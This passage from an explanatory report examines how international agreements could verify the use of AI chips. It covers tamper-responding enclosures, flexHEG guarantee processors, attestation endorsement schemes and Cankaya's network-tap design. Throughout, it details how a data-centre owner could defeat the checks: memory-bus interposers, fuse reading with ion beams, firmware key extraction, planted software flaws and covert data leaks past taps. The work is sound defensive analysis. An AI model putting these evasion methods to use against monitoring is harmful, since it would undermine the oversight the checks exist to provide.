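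Cutting the research bill from $10 million to $10,000 barely affects the deterrence condition in the worked example, because $10 million was already far too small to deter the owner. The effect is greater for a poorer state that could not have assembled the experts, or for a violation worth only a few million dollars. AI may also find more flaws of the copyable kind, which need no laboratory and few accomplices, and so reduce the chance of detection as well as the cost. It helps much less with fitting interposers to 1,250 servers or opening thousands of GPU packages without leaving marks.

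The verifier can use the same models to search for flaws before accepting a chip, and vendors can use them before manufacture. Vendors already have the full design, while a verifier would have to negotiate for access to it. Finding a flaw after the chips are in use is less helpful, because the verifier may have to reject every chip of that model, as with Milan.

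## What stronger protection could add, and the case for not relying on the chip

Some companies already design hardware on the assumption that its holder may attack it. One example is the hardware security module, a small sealed computer that banks use to store secret keys and to check PINs and sign transactions with them. A bank's own staff have physical access to the module and might attack it, so the bank's problem resembles a treaty verifier's more closely than a cloud customer's does.

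IBM's 4770, a module on a card that plugs into a server, combines three kinds of protection. Its hard cover provides tamper resistance, which makes interference slow and expensive. The module provides tamper evidence by leaving signs that someone can find later, such as an alert on the host computer. It also has a tamper response, which erases its keys and disables it when its sensors detect an attack. If this response works, an attacker who opens the device gains nothing because the keys are gone.

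### How a bank's module protects its keys

IBM's (2023) security policy for the card describes a detection matrix that senses anything penetrating it. IBM reveals little about how the matrix works, but Petrie and Aarne explain a common approach. The maker embeds a long, winding conductor in the enclosure, and the device continuously measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if a drill or probe breaks it.

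When the matrix senses entry, the card clears its most sensitive memory in less than a millisecond. It has very little to erase, because it keeps its signing key encrypted in flash memory and holds the key that decrypts it in a small battery-powered memory. Once the small memory is blank, the contents of the flash are useless. The card also needs those secrets to start up, so it never works again.

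Other sensors watch for attempts to get round the matrix:

| Condition | The card's reaction |
|---|---|
| Something penetrates the matrix | Erases its keys and stops working permanently |
| Temperature below −38 °C or above 90 °C | Erases its keys and stops working permanently |
| Battery below 2.4 volts | Erases its keys and stops working permanently |
| Temperature below 0 °C or above 83 °C in use | Stops until the temperature is normal, but keeps its keys |

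The lower temperature limit is needed because very cold memory can hold its contents for a while after losing power. Without the battery limit, an attacker could wait for the sensors to run out of power. But the battery limit also means that neglect can destroy a card, so an owner with something to hide could blame neglect for a destroyed card, unless the card's own report of the event contradicts this.

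The card has a level 4 certificate, the highest available, under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives an expiry date of 21 September 2026. It also marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. Makers can use that category to claim defences against power measurement, among other things. The certificate is therefore good evidence that the card resists attacks by drilling, temperature and voltage, but weak evidence that it resists an owner who records its power use for a year.

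Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the top rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and know of no public break of any. In the best-known attack on an older IBM module, the 4758, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys in 2001 through a flaw in its banking software, without opening the enclosure. A bigger and more complicated device, such as an AI server, would probably have more flaws of this kind.

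IBM's policy gives no price, and a card's price would be a poor guide to the cost of enclosing a GPU. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would tolerate paying an extra 1% to 2% normally, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if senior leaders supported it. For the declared site's 10,000 GPUs, at $30,000 each, those increases would come to $3 million to $6 million, $15 million and $60 million. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $10 billion gain in the earlier worked example.

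### Which attacks each measure would stop

Better memory encryption would deal with the cheapest attacks. Like Intel's original SGX, it would have to produce a new ciphertext at every write and provide freshness protection, which detects when someone has replaced current data with an older copy. The need for freshness protection has become more pressing since 2025. The Hacker News reports that DDRop, an attack using an interposer that costs less than $200, works on Intel's and AMD's server TEEs because they lack this protection.

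GPUs would need better encryption too. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating all the traffic to an H100's on-package memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power if its ordinary processing cores did the work. Dedicated circuits could do it more efficiently. The estimate leaves out the counters needed to detect replayed data.

The table compares better memory encryption with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened a server and an enclosure that responds to tampering.

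| Attack | Better memory encryption | Seal on the server | Responding enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, TEE.fail (reading the memory bus) | Stops it | Reveals it if inspectors check | Stops it if the sensors work |
| Battering RAM, DDRop (interfering with the memory bus) | Stops it | Reveals it if inspectors check | Stops it if the sensors work |
| Tapping a GPU's on-package memory | Stops it only if the GPU has it too | Reveals it if inspectors check | Stops it if the sensors work |
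| Voltage faults on the Secure Processor | No effect | Reveals it if inspectors check | Stops it if the sensors work |
| Reading fuses with an ion beam | No effect | Reveals a removed processor | Stops it only if it destroys the fused secret |
| Firmware flaws in AMD's Milan | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A flaw planted in the approved software | No effect | No effect | No effect |

An enclosure built around existing chips could still leave their keys exposed to an ion beam. IBM's card can erase its keys because they are held in battery-powered memory, but AMD and NVIDIA store their root secrets in fuses, which keep their contents without power. An owner could trigger the enclosure's tamper response, remove the dead processor and read the fuses in a laboratory. To prevent this, the enclosure would also have to burn the remaining fuses, or the verifier would have to rely on a separate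 signing key held in erasable memory.

A verifier may not need a tamper response. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking how a state has used its chips, provided the state couldn't tamper with many of them unnoticed. The seals and cameras that inspectors use on nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt, and data centres usually have cameras already. The seals would need to improve, since attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War designs. A tamper response becomes necessary when an agreement has to prevent future misuse, because a state that breaks the rules openly doesn't mind leaving evidence.

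### The difficulty of sealing a GPU

A B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to get out through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest running a thin protective layer between the chip and its cooler, but the layer would have to conduct heat very well. Alternatively, the enclosure could also contain the cooler. Air would then have to pass through the enclosure, perhaps through metal foam that blocks a straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

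The temperature sensors would also need carefully chosen limits. If designers copied those of IBM's card, a failed pump could heat a rack of GPUs past 90 °C and destroy their keys. If the response also disabled the chip, a false alarm in one enclosure in 1,000 each year would mean the declared site lost ten GPUs a year, worth $300,000, and had to explain each loss.

GPUs also break down. Suppose 5% of them fail each year:

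| GPUs in each enclosure | Enclosures at the site | Chance that one contains a failed GPU within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 8 | 1,250 | 34% |
| 72 | 139 | 98% |

With eight GPUs in each enclosure, technicians would have to open more than 400 of the 1,250 enclosures every year, and each repair would give the owner a chance to tamper. The site could instead leave failed GPUs inside and include spares. Larger enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but an attacker who defeats one gets access to every GPU in it.

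Another option, called a physically unclonable function, needs no battery. It can generate the secret key from the enclosure's own electrical properties, which vary slightly from one enclosure to the next. Drilling a hole changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key. But Petrie and Aarne caution that producing the key might take seconds, too slow to catch some attacks, and that a skilled attacker might probe the wires and circuits the key still has to pass through.

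### A guarantee processor inside the enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, which combines an enclosure that responds to tampering with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could see the data and instructions going in and out. To check a training limit, the guarantee processors on many chips would combine their records over authenticated links. They could then sign a statement that a training run had stayed below the limit, without revealing the run's exact size.

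If anyone tampered with the enclosure, a separate system would wipe the secrets on both chips. It could also blow many tiny fuses to make the AI chip unusable. Petrie and colleagues keep this system apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. However, they also suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip if its owner missed a required firmware update, which might be due every three months. A state might reasonably worry that its rivals would withhold an update during a crisis, even if the agreement gave several states a say in approving it.

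The design is meant to be open source, so that every party can look for backdoors. Petrie and Aarne would also scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. They suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result when their outputs differ.

Petrie and colleagues say the enclosures would need to "resist even highly-motivated nation states". They are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, but acknowledge that early versions may have to compromise on security. But Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the extra cost for each device is hard to estimate. Resistance to states is therefore a design goal, unsupported by any measurement of what an attack would cost. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara,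 Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which followed a workshop that included hardware security specialists, also treats protection against state-level tampering as an open challenge.

The practical work so far covers only parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail from outside, which could help show what kind of work the chip is doing. At the BSides Las Vegas security conference in 2025, researchers reported tests of physically destroying a GPU in response to tampering while limiting damage to its surroundings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an Oxford paper on monitoring AI data centres, cites work by Happel from the same year on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips. Neither the power prototype nor the destruction tests show whether a sealed GPU can run for years, stay cool and keep out a skilled attacker.

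Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimate that building it into all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for leading AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began now, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034. Adding the parts to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could separate them from the chip more easily, and each one would need protection on its way to the data centre.

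### Asking another organisation to vouch for the machine

A verifier can also check who controls a machine. *TEE Anchor*, from the Japanese company Acompany, adds an organisation's signature to the chip's report. The organisation reads the unique identifier of each of its CPUs and signs a certificate for it. The verifier checks an attestation report as usual, then confirms that the organisation has certified the identifier in it. If an attacker forges a report with a key stolen from a machine the organisation has not certified, the report carries that machine's identifier and the check fails.

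In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds and needed no new hardware. An organisation can also withdraw its signature from a suspect machine without waiting for Intel or AMD. Intel now supplies tools for its own version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, but they work only with Intel's TEEs.

*TEE Anchor* assumes the attacker can't physically reach the organisation's machines, so the declared site's owner couldn't usefully sign for its own machines. International inspectors could instead sign for the CPUs after visiting the site. Keys stolen from the owner's practice servers would then be useless, but the owner could still steal keys from the registered CPUs.

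The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, has a scheme that might suit rivals better. Its members keep a shared register of chips and their physical locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and can involve a visit by members and tamper-evident tags. This takes more work than *TEE Anchor*, but no single organisation can vouch for its own machines. The register still shows only where a machine was when it was added, so someone would have to keep watching it afterwards.

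The neutral host that *Attestable Audit* recommends, such as a cloud company, would not have to take over all 1,250 servers. The design deals with software whose developer wants to keep the code secret, in two steps:

1. A program in a TEE builds the software from its source code and signs a certificate linking the two.
2. Another program in a TEE tests the same source code and signs a certificate of the results.

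The verifier checks that both certificates refer to the same source code and that the finished program matches the one running at the site. It learns that the approved software passed the tests but does not see the code. The developer can reuse the certificates for every copy of the program, so a few machines at a neutral host could serve the whole site.

That would make it harder for the declared site's owner to plant a flaw in the approved software. The tests might still miss a well-hidden flaw. A developer can also run many kinds of test and show only the favorable results, so the agreement would have to specify which tests count. A neutral builder also would not protect the software once it was running on the owner's servers.

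Neutral hosting could start sooner than flexHEG because it uses existing chips. It would also be cheap for a few machines, but moving the whole site would mean building another data centre. The host could attack its own TEEs to steal the source code, or the model weights if it held those too. The parties would have to trust the host, the host's government and the chip vendor. Two rival powers may struggle to find a cloud company that satisfies both.

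### Checking the traffic instead of the chip

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that researchers should largely stop trying to build chips that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the paper as a working draft to attract criticism.

The case for not relying on the chip rests on how hard it is to prove that it contains nothing malicious. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any parts, and that this is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. This is a serious objection to flexHEG,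 because publishing the design helps only if the parties can tell that the finished chip matches it.

Under Cankaya's system, each party trusts its own devices and uses them to check the other side's. The monitored GPUs sit in groups, perhaps a few hundred to a group, with one monitored connection to the outside. Checking a user's request to an AI model would work roughly as follows:

1. The request and the answer cross the monitored connection, where a network tap copies the traffic and computes hashes of it.
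2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical fibre that splits the light, so the owner sees exactly what the verifier receives. The owner keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The owner feeds the data into a small, isolated computer room at the site. It holds at least three sets of machines: one that the owner trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
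5. Each set runs the model again on the request and compares the result with the recorded answer. It also checks whether the agreement allowed the work.
6. The machines release a verdict only if they all agree.

Both sides have to inspect only simple parts, such as the fibre splitter, which can be two strands of glass fused together. The machines that rerun the models can be ordinary GPUs that nobody trusts. A small, trusted device gives these GPUs the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer, so a compromised GPU can't copy it.

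Rerunning a model exactly is hard because GPUs round numbers differently depending on the order of their calculations. Cankaya proposes that the owner record the type of GPU, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and how many requests each chip processed together. Only this last number changes from moment to moment while a model is answering requests.

### What the owner could still attack

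This design makes most of the attacks on TEEs pointless. The owner would gain nothing by extracting keys from its own CPUs and GPUs, because the verifier wouldn't rely on their signatures. If the owner tapped a GPU's memory and replaced an approved model with another, the answers wouldn't match those the verifier's machines produced when they reran the sampled requests.

The taps would become the new target, because an owner that could make a tap hash fake traffic could forge reports again. But with 250 GPUs in each group, the declared site would have about 40 monitored connections to protect instead of 10,000 GPUs. The taps can also be very simple, with no software to attack, and the verifier can use devices from several sources and compare their output.

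The owner might also smuggle data past a tap by radio or along the power cables. Cankaya thinks filters and deliberate interference could keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second but not stop them entirely. At one kilobit a second, a 100-gigabyte model would take 25 years to send, while a 10-kilobyte description of a flaw in another country's computer network would take 80 seconds. The defence therefore works much better against secret training than against secret use of a model already on the site.

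Training is also harder to monitor because a large run moves huge amounts of data between groups of GPUs. The verifier would need either one enormous group of GPUs or taps fast enough for the internal network. Cankaya suggests sampling that traffic, but nobody has shown that ordinary fibre splitters work at the necessary speeds under realistic conditions.

Engineers also have not yet built a fixed-circuit version of the device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. They still need a secure way to install and power the taps, and an alarm channel that a state couldn't block. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* presents a tap whose hashes are checked by processors designed not to trust each other, but it leaves undeclared computing out of scope, and FlexHEG doesn't address it either.

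### Costs, secrets and guards

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the declared site's GPUs, those limits are $30 million and $3 million. Cankaya also wants deployment to take weeks or months, using parts already on sale. These are targets for a system that has not been built, and the unsolved problems could increase both the cost and the deployment time. But network taps are ordinary commercial products, and even with a delay of a year or two, the system would be ready sooner than most of Petrie and Aarne's range for new chips.

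Secrecy may be the hardest part to negotiate. The owner's data never leaves the site, but some of it passes through machines that a rival built. A malicious machine could leak one bit by giving a wrong answer that prevents a verdict, so the parties would have to agree on how many such failures to allow. Ten a year would reveal very little of a model's weights, but even one bit can matter if it reveals the answer to a well-chosen question. FlexHEG would keep the data inside the owner's hardware, but the owner would have to trust that the hardware has no backdoor.

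Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make it unnecessary for the rival to have machines in the computer room. Such a proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In one test that Cankaya cites, an A100 GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. To be 90% confident that no more than 0.1% of the owner's records were false, a verifier would need about 2,300 random samples. At the tested speed, 100 GPUs could prove all of them in about five hours. However, leading models are much larger, and the proofs don't yet reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

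Cankaya's system depends heavily on guards, cameras and inspectors to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, and to check that no cable bypasses a tap. The owner would have to let a rival's staff and sensors into one of its most sensitive buildings for as long as the agreement lasted. Some governments would find this harder to accept than a special chip. However, they would be relying on things they can watch for themselves, whereas with flexHEG they would also have to rely on factories and designers.

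Guards could also help while the servers still relied on ordinary TEEs. Petrie and Aarne think TEE-based software could provide some verification between states until better hardware arrives, especially alongside tamper evidence, intelligence work and independent sensors. If 20 guards cost $150,000 each a year, the total of $3 million would be 1% of the price of the declared site's GPUs. Their presence would make it much riskier for the owner to fit interposers to 125 servers, but they would see nothing unusual if the servers used Milan processors and the owner extracted the keys through firmware.
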